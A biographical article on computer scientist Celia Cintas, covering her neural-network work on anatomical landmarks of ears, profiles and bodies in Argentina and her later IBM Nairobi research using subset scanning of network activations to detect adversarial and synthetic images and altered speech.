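# Celia Cintas: from computer vision in Argentina to IBM Research Africa

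## Training in Argentina and the move to Nairobi

Celia Cintas is an Argentine computer scientist who works at IBM Research Africa in Nairobi. For her doctorate in Argentina, she trained neural networks to find anatomical points in photographs of people. Much of her work in Kenya has involved examining the numbers inside neural networks for signs that something is wrong with the input. She worked in biological anthropology and archaeology before turning to medicine and the reliability of AI models.

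Computer vision, the field she trained in, is the branch of computer science that extracts information from images, such as where a face is or whose face it is. Older vision programs relied on features that a programmer had chosen. A neural network is a program made of connected numerical units, and the computer learns the strengths of the connections from examples. Each unit multiplies each number it receives by the strength of the connection that carried it, adds up the results and applies a simple fixed function to the total. The result is the unit's activation for that input.

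Suppose a unit receives the numbers 3 and 1 along connections with strengths 2 and −4. The total is 6 − 4 = 2. A common function leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so the activation is 2. If the second input rises from 1 to 2, the total drops to −2 and the activation to zero. To train the network, a computer repeatedly runs it on examples with known answers, measures the error in its output and adjusts every connection strength slightly to reduce the error.

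A photograph has so many pixels that connecting each one separately to every unit in a neural network would be wasteful. A convolutional neural network instead applies the same small learned filters across the whole picture. A filter three pixels wide and three high has nine connection strengths. It fits in nine positions on an image of five pixels by five when moved one pixel at a time, and it produces one activation at each position. These nine activations form a small map of where the filter's pattern occurs. Each later layer applies its own filters to the maps from the layer before. Users normally see only the final output, but Cintas later studied the activations in between with Skyler Speakman, a colleague at IBM.

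### A doctorate between Bahía Blanca and Puerto Madryn

Cintas comes from Patagonia, in southern Argentina. In an interview for RSIP Vision's *MICCAI 2021 Daily* (2021), a newspaper for attendees of a medical imaging conference, she recalled that she started programming at seven, on a recycled computer. She was probably about 20 and studying for her bachelor's degree when somebody first paid her for code.

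Before her doctorate, Cintas was already working on anatomical landmarks, which are points with a fixed anatomical meaning that an observer can find on every individual. *Posicionamiento Automático de Landmarks Anatómicos en Ojos*, which she wrote with Claudio Delrieux and Rolando González-José in 2012, described Popeye, a program that located the corners and lids of the eyes in frontal photographs. They had tested it on only 30 images, and it still had trouble setting its brightness threshold, which had to vary with skin colour and with shadows under the eyes. The paper listed Cintas at the engineering faculty of the Universidad Nacional de la Patagonia San Juan Bosco. Her two co-authors later directed her doctorate. Delrieux worked at the Universidad Nacional del Sur, a public university in Bahía Blanca, and González-José led a group on human evolutionary biology at the Centro Nacional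 Patagónico (CENPAT), a research centre in Puerto Madryn.

Cintas received her doctorate in computer science from the Universidad Nacional del Sur, which IBM Research shortens to "Universidad del Sur" on its page about her. Her thesis, *Deep Landmarking*, is dated 24 September 2017 and reports work she did from April 2013 onward at the university's image sciences laboratory and at IPCSH-CONICET, the Patagonian institute for social and human sciences, which belongs to the Puerto Madryn centre. The title page lists Delrieux as the only director, though Cintas thanks both him and González-José as her directors in the acknowledgements. *Aplicación Bioantropológica para manipulación de landmarks faciales en 2D* (Cintas, Quinto-Sánchez and colleagues, 2014) had listed González-José as director and Delrieux as co-director.

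The subject of her thesis also changed. Its working title in 2014 included applications to forensic DNA phenotyping, the attempt to predict a person's appearance from a DNA sample. The 2012 paper had proposed this as one of two uses for Popeye, the other being the search for genes that influence facial traits. By 2017 the title no longer mentioned forensics, and the thesis was about the automatic recognition of anatomical structures in general. She had not left forensics entirely, since in 2016 she co-authored a review on predicting physical features and diseases from DNA.

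In between, Popeye had become PopEye and covered whole faces instead of just eyes, but it did not yet use a neural network. The 2014 version found a face with a standard detector and then fitted an existing statistical model of facial shape and appearance to it. Cintas and colleagues ran it on 4,013 photographs, and it processed 3,996 of them in a little over ten minutes. They estimated that a trained person, at four minutes a picture, would have needed about 266 hours without a break. They published no figure for how closely the program's facial points matched an expert's, but the difference in speed explains why a group of anthropologists wanted a computer scientist. Neural networks first appear in Cintas's list of talks in 2015, with a poster on how to build them with Lasagne, a Python library. By the time of the thesis, convolutional networks had become her main tool.

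Her funding came mostly from CONICET, Argentina's National Scientific and Technical Research Council, the state body that pays many of the country's researchers and doctoral students. She held one of its "strategic" scholarships in bioinformatics, for a term from April 2013 to April 2018. The university also provided a research grant.

### CANDELA and its volunteers

A network needs many photographs of different people, taken in a consistent way, to learn where anatomical points lie. Cintas had access to such a collection through CANDELA, the Consortium for the Analysis of the Diversity and Evolution of Latin Americans, an international group of scientists who study Latin Americans' biological diversity together with their social and cultural surroundings. In the thesis, Cintas describes the consortium's general aim as testing hypotheses that matter to anthropology and to biological and medical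 research. One theme was how people's sense of identity relates to their appearance, genetic ancestry and social environment.

The consortium recruited in cities in Mexico, Colombia, Peru, Chile and Brazil. It did not recruit in Argentina, although an Argentine institute and an Argentine funder took part. About 7,500 people volunteered, and the project's first publication, in 2014, covered 7,342 of them. Each volunteer gave a blood sample, answered a socioeconomic questionnaire, and let the researchers take general body measurements and photographs of the face. The study linked these three kinds of information for each person. Automatic measurement was useful because geneticists can only look for genes that affect the shape of a nose or an ear once thousands of noses or ears have been measured.

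Collecting blood, facial data and social data from the same people calls for ethical review. Cintas lists approvals by committees at the Universidad Nacional Autónoma de México and the Escuela Nacional de Antropología e Historia in Mexico, the Universidad de Tarapacá in Chile, two Brazilian universities (the federal university of Rio Grande do Sul and a state university in Bahia) and University College London. A 2009 grant from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that funds research, paid for sampling in all five countries. Britain's Biotechnology and Biological Sciences Research Council paid for the genetic analysis. CONICET made three awards for work connected with CANDELA, one of which supported her doctorate.

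Cintas also co-authored some of the project's biology papers. In two of them, both with Mirsha Quinto-Sánchez as first author, the team studied fluctuating asymmetry, the small random differences between the left and right sides of a face. They compared it with genetic ancestry in one paper and found no relation to socioeconomic status in the other. Other members of the consortium used the same volunteers to study skin colour and to find seven regions of the genome strongly linked to variation in ear shape.

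During her doctorate she spent six months at University College London, where, as she told RSIP Vision, she worked "with genetics and statistics". CANDELA is a reasonable guess as the reason for the visit, because the college hosted the consortium's website and gave one of its ethics approvals, but she has not said so explicitly.

### Teaching and organising in scientific Python

While working on her thesis, Cintas became active among scientists who program in Python, a free language with many free libraries for numerical work. They meet at SciPy conferences, which have national and regional editions. SciPy Argentina took place in Puerto Madryn in May 2013, a month after she started her doctorate. In *SciPyArgentina2013 Debrief*, Cintas and Defossé (2013) counted 255 registrations and 180 attendees, plus 50 high school students, for whom there were talks on robotics and game development.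 Sponsors helped pay for speakers' and students' travel and lodging, which mattered because the town is in Patagonia, far from most Argentine universities.

She began presenting abroad herself the next summer. The programme of EuroPython (2014), the main European conference for Python users, lists her half-hour talk on 3D sensors in Berlin on 23 July. She also brought a poster about her anthropological software. Its abstract, in EuroPython's *PopEye* (2014), says that placing landmarks by hand was stressful and took far too much time, and that the automatic tool came out of that experience. She aimed it at novices.

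Most of what followed was teaching, and the subjects matched what she was learning for her thesis. In 2015, at SciPy Latin America in Posadas, she introduced the common Python libraries for handling and plotting data. At the 2016 edition in Florianópolis, Brazil, she ran two workshops, one on machine learning with the library scikit-learn and one on fast computation with PyOpenCL, which lets Python programs use graphics processors. Later that year she gave a workshop on deep learning (neural networks with many layers) at PyCon Argentina in Bahía Blanca. She called it "El despertar de la fuerza", after the Spanish title of the Star Wars film *The Force Awakens*. In 2017 she gave versions of it, as workshops and talks, in Buenos Aires, Campana, Cardiff and Dublin.

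Cintas also co-chaired several SciPy Latin America conferences, according to her website. For the SciPy conference in the United States, she was financial aid co-chair from 2016 to 2019 and diversity co-chair from 2020 to 2022. She is a member of LinuxChix Argentina, a group for women who use free software. In the 2021 interview, she named it, PyLadies and Las de Sistemas among the communities that isolated newcomers might look for. She advised RSIP Vision's readers that anyone in a privileged position who can help others grow should do so.

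Cintas put her thesis code in a public repository and shared the trained networks and data online, so that other scientists could use them directly or train their own models from them. She still favored this approach years later. Asked in the IEEE Signal Processing Society's *Industry Leader in Signal Processing and Machine Learning* (2024) how a new idea overcomes resistance, she said that technical people adopt methods they can easily reproduce, and recommended adding blogs and talks to the formal paper to reach wider audiences.

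### From Jaén to Nairobi

After returning from London, Cintas went to the University of Jaén, in southern Spain, as a visiting postdoctoral researcher. There she applied machine learning to archaeology and cultural heritage. The subject was new to her, but as in her earlier work, specialists had many objects to describe and a program might be able to help.

Cintas was on her way home from Spain when Aisha Walcott-Bryant, a research manager who ran the healthcare work at IBM's Nairobi laboratory, emailed her to propose a conversation about how her health-related research in Latin America might carry over to the lab. The speaker's note for *Invited talk by Aisha Walcott*, given at the machine learning conference ICLR, describes her team's work on health systems, climate and water in emerging countries. Cintas told RSIP Vision that when the call ended she announced, "We're moving to Nairobi!"

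She said she was attracted by the problems, which were complex and crossed disciplines, and by having the main experts in each field on hand to tell a computer scientist which ideas made sense. She contrasted this with doing computer science alone "in a cave". Her work with CANDELA had been similar, with anthropologists and biologists supplying both the question and the correct answers. She also said that she had arrived in Kenya without preconceptions, saw similarities between Latin American cultures and the local one, and was pleasantly surprised to find such an international group in such a young laboratory.

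She has not given a public date for the move, but it was most likely in 2018 or 2019. Her thesis work ran until late September 2017 and her post in Jaén was postdoctoral, so she is unlikely to have joined IBM before the end of that year. Papers with her IBM address had appeared by February 2020, and in the 2021 interview she remembered Nairobi's traffic jams from before the pandemic.

At IBM she first joined the healthcare team, where she told RSIP Vision she stayed for "one or two years". By 2021 she had moved to the laboratory's AI science team, which works on the methods themselves. In the same interview she said that students who have just learned the tools want to solve problems with them, and that they start to ask why the problems happen, when, and to whom only as they gain research experience.

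## Teaching a network to mark ears, profiles and bodies

To compare thousands of ears, anthropologists first have to turn each photograph into numbers. They traditionally measured distances, such as the height of the ear or the width of the lobe. Cintas points out in her thesis that two different shapes can have the same set of distances. A square and a flattened diamond, for example, can both have four sides of 5 centimetres. In geometric morphometrics, the statistical study of biological shape, researchers instead record the coordinates of landmarks. The coordinates preserve the arrangement of the points, so researchers can redraw the shape from them.

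### Landmarks and Procrustes analysis

One landmark of the ear is the notch just below the tragus, the small flap in front of the ear canal. The outer rim is a long smooth curve with hardly any points this distinctive, so researchers place semi-landmarks at intervals along it. Together these record the outline, though a single semi-landmark has no anatomical meaning.

Raw coordinates also depend on where the person stood, how far away the camera was and how the head was tilted. Procrustes analysis removes these effects, leaving only the shape. It first moves the average of the points, called the centroid, to the origin. It then rescales the figure to a standard size, measured as the square root of the summed squared distances from the points to the centroid. Finally, it rotates the figure to minimize the sum of squared distances between its points and the matching points of a reference figure.

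Two triangles with three landmarks each have sizes √12 and √48, so the second is twice as large as the first.

| Step | First triangle | Second triangle |
|---|---|---|
| As measured | (0, 0), (3, 0), (0, 3) | (10, 2), (10, 8), (4, 2) |
| Centroid moved to the origin | (−1, −1), (2, −1), (−1, 2) | (2, −2), (2, 4), (−4, −2) |
| Second triangle halved | (−1, −1), (2, −1), (−1, 2) | (1, −1), (1, 2), (−2, −1) |
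| Second triangle turned 90° clockwise | (−1, −1), (2, −1), (−1, 2) | (−1, −1), (2, −1), (−1, 2) |

The triangles now coincide, so they have the same shape. If the last landmark of the second triangle had been at (1, 2) instead of (4, 2), moving, rescaling and rotating could not have made them coincide, and the remaining gaps would measure the difference in shape. For a whole sample, the computer rotates each figure to fit the average of the others and repeats this until the fit stops improving.

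### The trouble with marking by hand

Somebody has to place all these points on every picture. Cintas could find hand-placed ear landmarks for only 2,735 of CANDELA's roughly 7,500 volunteers. Annotators also get tired and distracted, and they place the same point differently from each other and from their own earlier attempts.

In *Socioeconomic Status Is Not Related with Facial Fluctuating Asymmetry*, Quinto-Sánchez, Cintas and colleagues (2017) measured the error in marking faces by hand. Two observers had placed the 34 landmarks used to study facial asymmetry, and the marking was repeated for 200 people to check it. The mean square, a measure of variation, was 9.0 millionths for the asymmetry and 7.2 millionths for the measurement error, so the asymmetry varied only about a quarter more than the noise from marking the same face again. With an effect this small, a study needs both careful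 marking and a large sample, which compete for the annotators' time.

### The ear network

In *Automatic ear detection and feature extraction using Geometric Morphometrics*, Cintas, Quinto-Sánchez and colleagues trained a convolutional neural network to mark ears. *IET Biometrics* accepted the paper in December 2016 and published it in the May 2017 issue. The team had one side view of each of 2,735 people, with 7 landmarks and 38 semi-landmarks per ear. They used 2,051 images for training and 684 for validation. They kept images in which hair or earrings covered part of the ear, to test whether the method still worked.

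The program first searches the full photograph, which measures 2,136 by 3,216 pixels, for the ear. It uses the Viola–Jones method, an older technique that compares the brightness of neighbouring rectangles. The team trained it on 133 image regions with ears and 667 without. In 185 test images, it found the ear in 92.43%, picked the wrong place in 5.95% and found nothing in 1.62%. The program then stretches the contrast, shrinks the region around the ear to 96 × 96 pixels and feeds it to the network. The network's 90 outputs are the horizontal and vertical positions of the 45 points.

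The best of the three networks that Cintas and colleagues tried has six convolutional layers, followed by two fully connected layers of 1,500 units, in which every unit connects to every unit of the layer before. It has 8,622,970 adjustable parameters. The layer sizes imply that only about 91,000 of these belong to the convolutional filters and nearly all the rest are in the fully connected layers. The training set supplied only about 185,000 coordinates (90 for each of 2,051 images), so the network had more than enough capacity to memorise them instead of learning anything useful about new ears. To counter this, they added mirrored copies of some pictures and used dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training so that no unit can depend on particular others.

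Training took about 25 hours on graphics cards. After that, an ordinary computer needed less than 5 milliseconds to mark an ear.

### How accurate was it?

On the validation images, the network had an r² of 0.709, a root mean square error (RMSE) of 2.296 and a Pearson correlation of 0.988. The correlation is much closer to 1 than the r² because the two measure different things.

RMSE is the typical size of an error. It is apparently measured in pixels of the 96-pixel crop, so a coordinate was typically off by a little over 2% of the picture's width. The r² compares the network with a program that places every point at its average position, whatever the photograph shows. That program scores about 0 (Cintas measured 0.003), and perfect marking scores 1. The network scored 0.709, which means its squared error was about 71% lower than that program's.

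Pearson's correlation measures how closely the predicted and true coordinates follow a straight line when plotted against each other. High correlations are easy to get with ears because the lobe is always near the bottom and the rim always near the top. Suppose two people have lobes at heights 18 and 22 and rims at 78 and 82. A program that always predicts 20 for the lobe and 80 for the rim captures none of the difference between the two people, and its r² for each point is 0. Yet if we pool the four heights, the correlation between its predictions and the true values is 0.998. The published figures are consistent with each other if the team pooled the coordinates in this way for the correlation but not for r². In that case, even a program that always predicted the average ear would have had a correlation of about 0.96. This makes r² more useful for studying how people's ears differ.

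Cintas and colleagues wrote that the network's performance "matches human landmarking", and the Spanish summary of the thesis describes it as equalling or surpassing that of experts. This may be true, but they did not show it, because they measured the network's distance from one set of human labels and gave no figure for how far two annotators differ on the same ear. The network is about as good as the experts if two of them typically differ by 2 or 3 pixels, but much worse if they differ by half a pixel. The face study had measured disagreement between observers, but on other points, in three dimensions and in other units, so its figures can't be used here. The experts also had the advantage of working on the full-size photographs, in which several pixels correspond to one pixel of the crop.

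The error also varied by point and was 1.09 for the upper tragus but 2.60 for the lower end of the rim. Judging by the averages, the network placed the semi-landmarks somewhat less accurately than the seven landmarks. Some of that error may be harmless, because a semi-landmark can slide along the rim without changing the outline much.

Other collections of ear photographs had no expert landmarks to compare with, so the team could only show the results as pictures. Some were of rotated ears, which the training set had lacked.

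### Telling people apart by their ears

The team also ran a preliminary trial to see whether the 45 points could identify a person. They used 8,354 photographs of 1,458 people, with four to six per person covering both ears. The network marked the ears, and Procrustes analysis removed differences in position, size and rotation. A separate classifier, which combines many partly random decision trees, then learned to identify the person. Over ten rounds, each with 20% of the pictures held back for testing, it identified the right person 91.1% of the time on average, compared with less than 0.1% for random guessing.

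So the points carry information about the individual, even when a network has placed them with some error. But the team split the data by photograph rather than by person, so the classifier had already trained on other pictures of the people in the test. Those pictures were probably very similar. Quinto-Sánchez, Adhikari and colleagues (2015), in *Facial Asymmetry and Genetic Ancestry in Latin American Admixed Populations*, describe a protocol of three series of photographs per volunteer, each with one view of each side, which would account for the six pictures. We therefore can't tell from this trial how well the method would work on a photograph from another year or another camera. The team also didn't test whether the program can recognise that a person is not in the collection, which a forensic examiner would need to know because the person in the picture may not be on file.

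Cintas and colleagues also ranked the coordinates by how much they contributed to identification. They reported that the top ten all lay in the inner structure of the ear, and described this as a new finding. The evidence is modest, because each of the ten had a weight of between 1.36% and 1.51%, compared with 1.11% if all 90 coordinates were weighted equally. By the paper's numbering, two of the ten also belong to points where the ear joins the head, which most people wouldn't count as inner structure.

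### Profiles and bodies

In the thesis, Cintas extended the method from ears to whole profiles. She trained on 1,658 side views and validated on 415, with each whole photograph reduced to 96 × 96 pixels. One network learned to locate 41 points, and another learned 27 of them. The 41-point network had an r² of 0.928 and an RMSE of 1.35, and the 27-point network had an r² of 0.938 and an RMSE of 1.22. Both did much better than guessing the average position, which gave an RMSE of 5.03. Cintas attributed the difference between the networks to the 14 extra points, some of which even experts found hard to locate, so the network had learned the noise in their labels.

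She then used the automatically placed points to classify gender as male or female in 10,843 profile images of 1,907 people. The larger set of points gave an accuracy of 87.9%, against 83.7% for the smaller set. The extra points were hard to mark but worth keeping, because they included some on the forehead and chin, where the faces of men and women tend to differ. About 58% of the images showed men, so a program that always answered "male" would be right about 58% of the time. Cintas does not describe keeping all of one person's pictures in either the training set or the test set. If some people appeared in both, the accuracy for people the program had not seen before would probably be lower.

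Bodies were harder, because she had few examples and each scan contained about 100,000 points in space. She had 450 synthetic bodies from a modelling program and scans of 149 real people, made with the approval of a hospital ethics committee in Puerto Madryn. She used principal component analysis, which finds the main ways a set of examples varies, to reduce each body to 10 numbers that together covered 85% of the variation. A small network without convolutions turned these numbers into the positions of 15 landmarks, such as the kneecaps, the hip joints and the top of the head.

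The r² was 0.957 for real and synthetic bodies together, three quarters of which were synthetic. The two kinds also differed clearly in the first few of the 10 numbers, so the result is weaker evidence about real people than it seems. Another version reached 0.959, but Cintas rejected it because its errors on training and validation data had diverged, a sign of memorisation. She called this work a first approximation. With money from CITES, a business accelerator, it also led to a prototype called 3DLabs, meant for tracking athletes' training, fitting clothes sold online and monitoring weight.

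### Partly hidden ears

Cintas had found during her doctorate that she could do without the separate ear detector. A network that marked the ear directly on the whole photograph placed the points less precisely, but it located the ear in 97.29% of the same 185 test images, compared with 92.43% for Viola–Jones.

In April 2019, Cintas, Delrieux and colleagues developed this idea in *Automatic Ear Detection and Segmentation over Partially Occluded Profile Face Images*. They trained a smaller network on the CANDELA ears and tested it on 219 profile photographs of 114 people from the CVL Face Database, a public collection they had not used for training. They covered random parts of the pictures with black boxes. For comparison, they ran the ready-made Viola–Jones ear detector from OpenCV, a free vision library.

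| Part of the picture covered | Ears found by Viola–Jones | Ears found by the network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.3% | 94.1% |
| 10.1% (three boxes) | 60.2% | 90.0% |
| 17.9% (five boxes) | 47.4% | 86.8% |
| 23.7% (seven boxes) | 46.1% | 83.2% |

The network lost 11 percentage points between the first row and the last, and Viola–Jones lost 34. Cintas and colleagues counted a detection as correct if all 45 points fell anywhere inside a rectangle they had drawn around the ear, so the test measured whether the ear was found, not how accurately it was marked. The boxes fell anywhere on the picture, so many must have missed the ear. But the test was stricter than the identification trial in one respect, because it used people who were not in the network's training data, photographed with another camera.

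The team also used the points to cut the ear out of the picture. They computed the points' convex hull, the outline a rubber band would make if stretched around them. Most detectors return a rectangle, which also includes skin, hair and background. The hull leaves most of that out, so a later program has fewer irrelevant pixels to process.

### What the anthropologists gained

A network that marks 684 ears in about a second makes it practical to measure every volunteer in a project like CANDELA. It also marks the same picture the same way every time, which a tired annotator might not do, although it may repeat the same mistake too.

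The facial asymmetry studies show why anthropologists wanted such large samples. Some earlier researchers, with samples of 80 to 392 people, had reported that poorer people have less symmetrical faces, supposedly because hardship disturbs growth. Quinto-Sánchez and colleagues tested this in 2017 on 2,019 volunteers, using salary, education and household goods as measures of socioeconomic status. They found that asymmetry was related to age, sex and genetic ancestry, but not consistently to poverty. Two of their four composite measures of wealth were weakly associated with asymmetry, but those two mostly reflected which goods a household owned, such as a dishwasher or a motorcycle, rather than how well off it was. The team acknowledged that the sample did not cover extreme poverty. In a 2015 study of 4,104 volunteers, Quinto-Sánchez and colleagues had found lower asymmetry in people who had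 inherited differing versions of more of their genes.

In both studies, two observers placed all the landmarks by hand instead of using Cintas's network. The effects were barely larger than the marking error, so an automatic method would first have to prove at least as consistent as those observers. Cintas had not published that comparison for faces or ears.

### Uses and privacy

Cintas and colleagues also saw uses for the method in research on the genetics of ear shape, disorders of ear development and forensic questions. They were trying it on photographs of large marine animals to tell individuals apart. Another project, described in the thesis, aimed to estimate the sex of unidentified skeletons from the outline of a notch in the hip bone, beginning with 130 images from a university collection in Mexico.

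They discussed biometric identification more than any other use. They considered the ear well suited to it because the ear changes little with age or facial expression and a camera can capture it from a distance. Capturing ears from a distance also makes it possible to identify people without their consent, which the ear papers do not discuss.

CANDELA owns the volunteers' photographs and landmarks and, for privacy reasons, does not release them. Other scientists can run the trained network on their own pictures, but they can't repeat the original training or check the reported accuracy on the same ears. The consent agreement also barred the researchers from publishing volunteers' pictures in papers or on websites, so the full-size sample photograph in the ear paper shows a co-author, Mirsha Quinto-Sánchez.

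## Searching activations for anomalies with Skyler Speakman

Cintas did most of her work on activations with Skyler Speakman, who has a doctorate from Carnegie Mellon University. By 2022 Speakman led the Nairobi laboratory's AI science team, according to a speaker's biography from DS-I Africa (2022), a consortium for health data science.

They used subset scanning, which searches for the group of data points that together differ most from what would be expected. Speakman had helped develop the method at Carnegie Mellon years before Cintas came to Nairobi.

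### From disease outbreaks to neural networks

Subset scanning grew out of statistical methods for finding clusters on a map, such as outbreaks of disease. Neill, in *Subset Scanning for Event and Pattern Detection*, gives the example of several nearby hospitals that each receive slightly more emergency patients than usual. The rise at any one hospital is too small to notice, and it may be lost in the regional total. Older methods looked for clusters inside circles, so they were weak at finding long or irregular ones. A computer could in principle try every combination of places, but the number of combinations doubles with each place added.

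Daniel Neill, then at Carnegie Mellon, proved in *Fast subset scan for spatial pattern detection* (2012) that for many scoring formulas a computer can find the best combination after checking only a few candidates. For the 97 postal districts of the county around Pittsburgh, the search takes about 40 milliseconds, whereas trying every combination would take about 10²⁰ years. When Neill added simulated outbreaks to real hospital records, a version of the scan that considered only neighbouring places detected them two days sooner than the circular search and missed fewer than half as many.

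McFowland, Speakman and Neill (2013), in *Fast Generalized Subset Scan for Anomalous Pattern Detection*, extended the search to records without map locations. One of their examples is pineapple shipments from the same country, each somewhat too heavy because smugglers have hollowed out the fruit and filled it with drugs. A single heavy shipment might be chance, but a group of similar ones is suspicious. They scored groups by their p-values, and Cintas later used this form of the method.

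In 2018 Speakman, Edward McFowland and three IBM colleagues published *Subset Scanning Over Neural Network Activations*, which treated a network's activations as the data to search. Cintas was not an author, so the mathematics and the idea of applying it to neural networks predate her part in the work. From 2020 she helped extend the method to other networks and other kinds of anomaly. *Deep Mining* (Speakman, Cintas and colleagues, 2020) searched the activations of a 20-layer image classifier for groups of altered photographs. Detection improved as the share of altered images in a group rose, because the altered images produced unusual activations at some of the same units.

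### How the search works

The first step is to run the network on a sample of normal inputs and record the activation of every unit. The second is to run it on a new input and compare each activation with the recorded ones. If there are M normal inputs, the empirical p-value of a unit is

p = (1 + number of normal inputs with an activation at least as high) / (M + 1).

Suppose M is 999 and 9 of the normal inputs gave an activation at least as high as the new one. Then p is 10/1,000, or 0.01, so the new activation is unusually high. The added 1s keep p from being zero.

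This formula detects only unusually high activations, since unusually low ones get p-values near 1. It also handles ties poorly. Many units output zero for many inputs, and a new activation of zero always gets p = 1, because no recorded activation can be lower. McFowland and Speakman had handled ties in 2013 by giving each value a range of p-values, but Cintas and her co-authors simplified this by using only the upper end of the range. *Efficient Representation of the Activation Space in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) describes the resulting bias towards high p-values, which can hide some anomalies.

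In the third step, the computer scores groups of units. If the input is normal, about 5% of the p-values should fall below 0.05, about 10% below 0.10, and so on. A group with many more low p-values than this is suspicious. The score of a group S is

F(S) = max over α of N(S) · KL(N_α(S)/N(S), α).

Here N(S) is the number of p-values in the group, α is a threshold between 0 and 1, and N_α(S) is the number of p-values in the group that fall below α. "Max over α" means that the computer tries different thresholds and keeps the highest score. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the observed share x of low p-values is from the expected share y:

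KL(x, y) = x ln(x/y) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x)/(1 − y)).

It is zero when the two shares are equal. Multiplying by N(S) gives more weight to larger groups, because a surplus of low p-values is less likely to occur by chance in a larger group. Statisticians call this the Berk–Jones score, after the two who proposed it in 1979.

For example, five units might have p-values of 0.01, 0.03, 0.04, 0.40 and 0.70, with α still at 0.05. The computer sorts the units by p-value and adds them one at a time, starting with the lowest.

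| p-values in the group | Share below 0.05 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 of 1 | 3.00 |
| 0.01, 0.03 | 2 of 2 | 5.99 |
| 0.01, 0.03, 0.04 | 3 of 3 | 8.99 |
| 0.01, 0.03, 0.04, 0.40 | 3 of 4 | 6.79 |
| All five | 3 of 5 | 5.72 |

The group made up of the first three units has the highest score. Five units can form 31 groups, but the computer had to check only 5 of them. It can skip a group such as 0.01 and 0.40, because swapping the 0.40 for the 0.03 gives a group of the same size with more low p-values, which scores higher. Neill's result, the linear-time subset scanning property, guarantees that the best group consists of the top few units in the sorted list. With J units, there are J candidates to check instead of 2 to the power of J.

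The full method also varies the threshold α, setting it to the highest p-value in each candidate group. The three winning units then score 3 · ln(1/0.04), or 9.66, which is still the highest score.

These scores have no meaning on their own, because the search always picks the most suspicious group it can find. A layer with 16,384 units will have about 819 p-values below 0.05 even for a typical normal image, and those units alone would score about 2,450. So the computer also has to score other normal inputs and compare the new input's score with theirs. Neill warns that searching so many groups can produce many false alarms, and suggests calibrating the scores on past data.

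### Altered images

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. In an image, the change can be too small for a person to see. An autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it, can help detect such changes. It tends to rebuild altered images less accurately, so earlier detectors measured the average error over all the pixels. But if an attack alters only some of the pixels, the average may hardly change.

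Cintas and Speakman wrote *Detecting Adversarial Attacks via Subset Scanning of Autoencoder Activations and Reconstruction Error* for the 2020 International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI). Their co-authors included McFowland, by then at the University of Minnesota, and Victor Akinwande of the Nairobi laboratory. They used three standard collections of small images: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10 (colour photographs of animals and vehicles). The autoencoder for the first two had only 4,385 parameters. The team recorded its activations on 7,000 normal images, then tested the scan on 1,500 other normal images and 1,500 altered images that had fooled a separate classifier.

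They reported the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen altered image scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. An AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. In the autoencoder's first layer, the AUC ranged from 0.859 to 1.0 for four published attacks on images of digits and clothing.

Detection was much worse in deeper layers. The AUC was around 0.5 or lower in most of them, and it fell to 0.161 for one attack on the digits. Cintas and colleagues explained that the autoencoder maps an altered image back towards what it learned from its training data, so altered and normal images look alike in the deeper layers. This accounts for values near 0.5. An AUC of 0.161 is harder to explain, because it means that the normal images usually looked more anomalous than the altered ones. One possible reason is that the attack lowered activations, a change that the p-values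 do not capture.

The team compared the first layer with Defense-GAN, an existing detector that tries to reproduce an image with a generator trained on normal images and measures the difference. The table gives AUCs for one attack. The percentages are the most the attack could change any pixel, as a share of the full brightness range.

| Images and size of change | Defense-GAN | Scan of pixel errors | Scan of activations |
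|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 1% | 0.234 | 0.983 | 1.0 |
| Clothing, 1% | 0.353 | 0.672 | 0.974 |
| Clothing, 25% | 0.969 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Colour photographs, 10% | 0.410 | 0.600 | 0.755 |
| Colour photographs, 30% | 0.503 | 0.935 | 0.997 |

Subset scanning's advantage was largest for subtle changes. Defense-GAN did almost as well on clothing when the changes were large, but it never did much better than guessing on the colour photographs. The photographs were harder for subset scanning too, and a change of 10% is quite visible.

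For the middle column, the team searched for groups of pixels that the autoencoder had rebuilt unusually badly. This shows which parts of a picture looked anomalous. It also beat the plain average error in all eight comparisons on digits and clothing. The AUC rose from 0.574 to 0.992 for one attack on the digits, but only from 0.935 to 0.956 for one on clothing. The third baseline, a one-class support vector machine (a program that learns a boundary around normal examples), never exceeded 0.637. Cintas and colleagues suspected that clothing was harder because the autoencoder rebuilt it less accurately, so even normal pictures contained groups of badly rebuilt pixels.

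### Altered speech

Cintas co-authored a similar study of sound led by Akinwande, *Identifying Audio Adversarial Examples via Anomalous Pattern Detection* (Akinwande, Speakman and colleagues, 2020). The team scanned two speech recognition systems for recordings altered to make the system write down different words. On DeepSpeech, the best layer reached an AUC of 0.973 on one set of recordings and 0.982 on another, compared with 0.936 and 0.930 for an existing detector that looks for inconsistencies over time. On Lingvo, which faced a more sophisticated attack, the best AUC was only 0.755.

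The choice of layer mattered even more than it had for images. The layer just before the best one in DeepSpeech had AUCs of 0.158 and 0.038, so a user who picked it would have flagged mostly normal recordings. Akinwande and colleagues left the problem of choosing a layer to future work. Their test sets were small, with at most 200 normal and 100 altered recordings each. They also reported every layer's result on the same recordings, so the best figures are probably somewhat optimistic.

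### Synthetic images

Cintas, Speakman and colleagues next searched groups of images instead of single ones. *Pattern Detection in the Activation Space for Identifying Synthesized Content* (2021) describes their search for pictures made by generative adversarial networks (GANs), then a leading technology for synthetic faces. A GAN trains a generator, which makes images, against a discriminator, which tries to tell them from real ones. The team scanned the discriminator's activations. McFowland and Akinwande were co-authors again, and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of the Nairobi laboratory joined them.

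The p-values for a group of images form a table with a row for each image and a column for each unit. The computer starts with a random set of columns and finds the rows that give the highest score with them. It then finds the best columns for those rows, and repeats the two steps until the score stops rising. The linear-time property ensures that each step finds the best choice, but the whole procedure can still end on a combination that is only better than similar ones, so the computer repeats it from several random starting sets.

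Scanning one image took 62 seconds on a desktop computer, and scanning a thousand took 248.5 seconds, or about a quarter of a second each. Most of the 62 seconds was evidently fixed overhead, so the method was more practical for checking images in large batches than one by one as they arrived.

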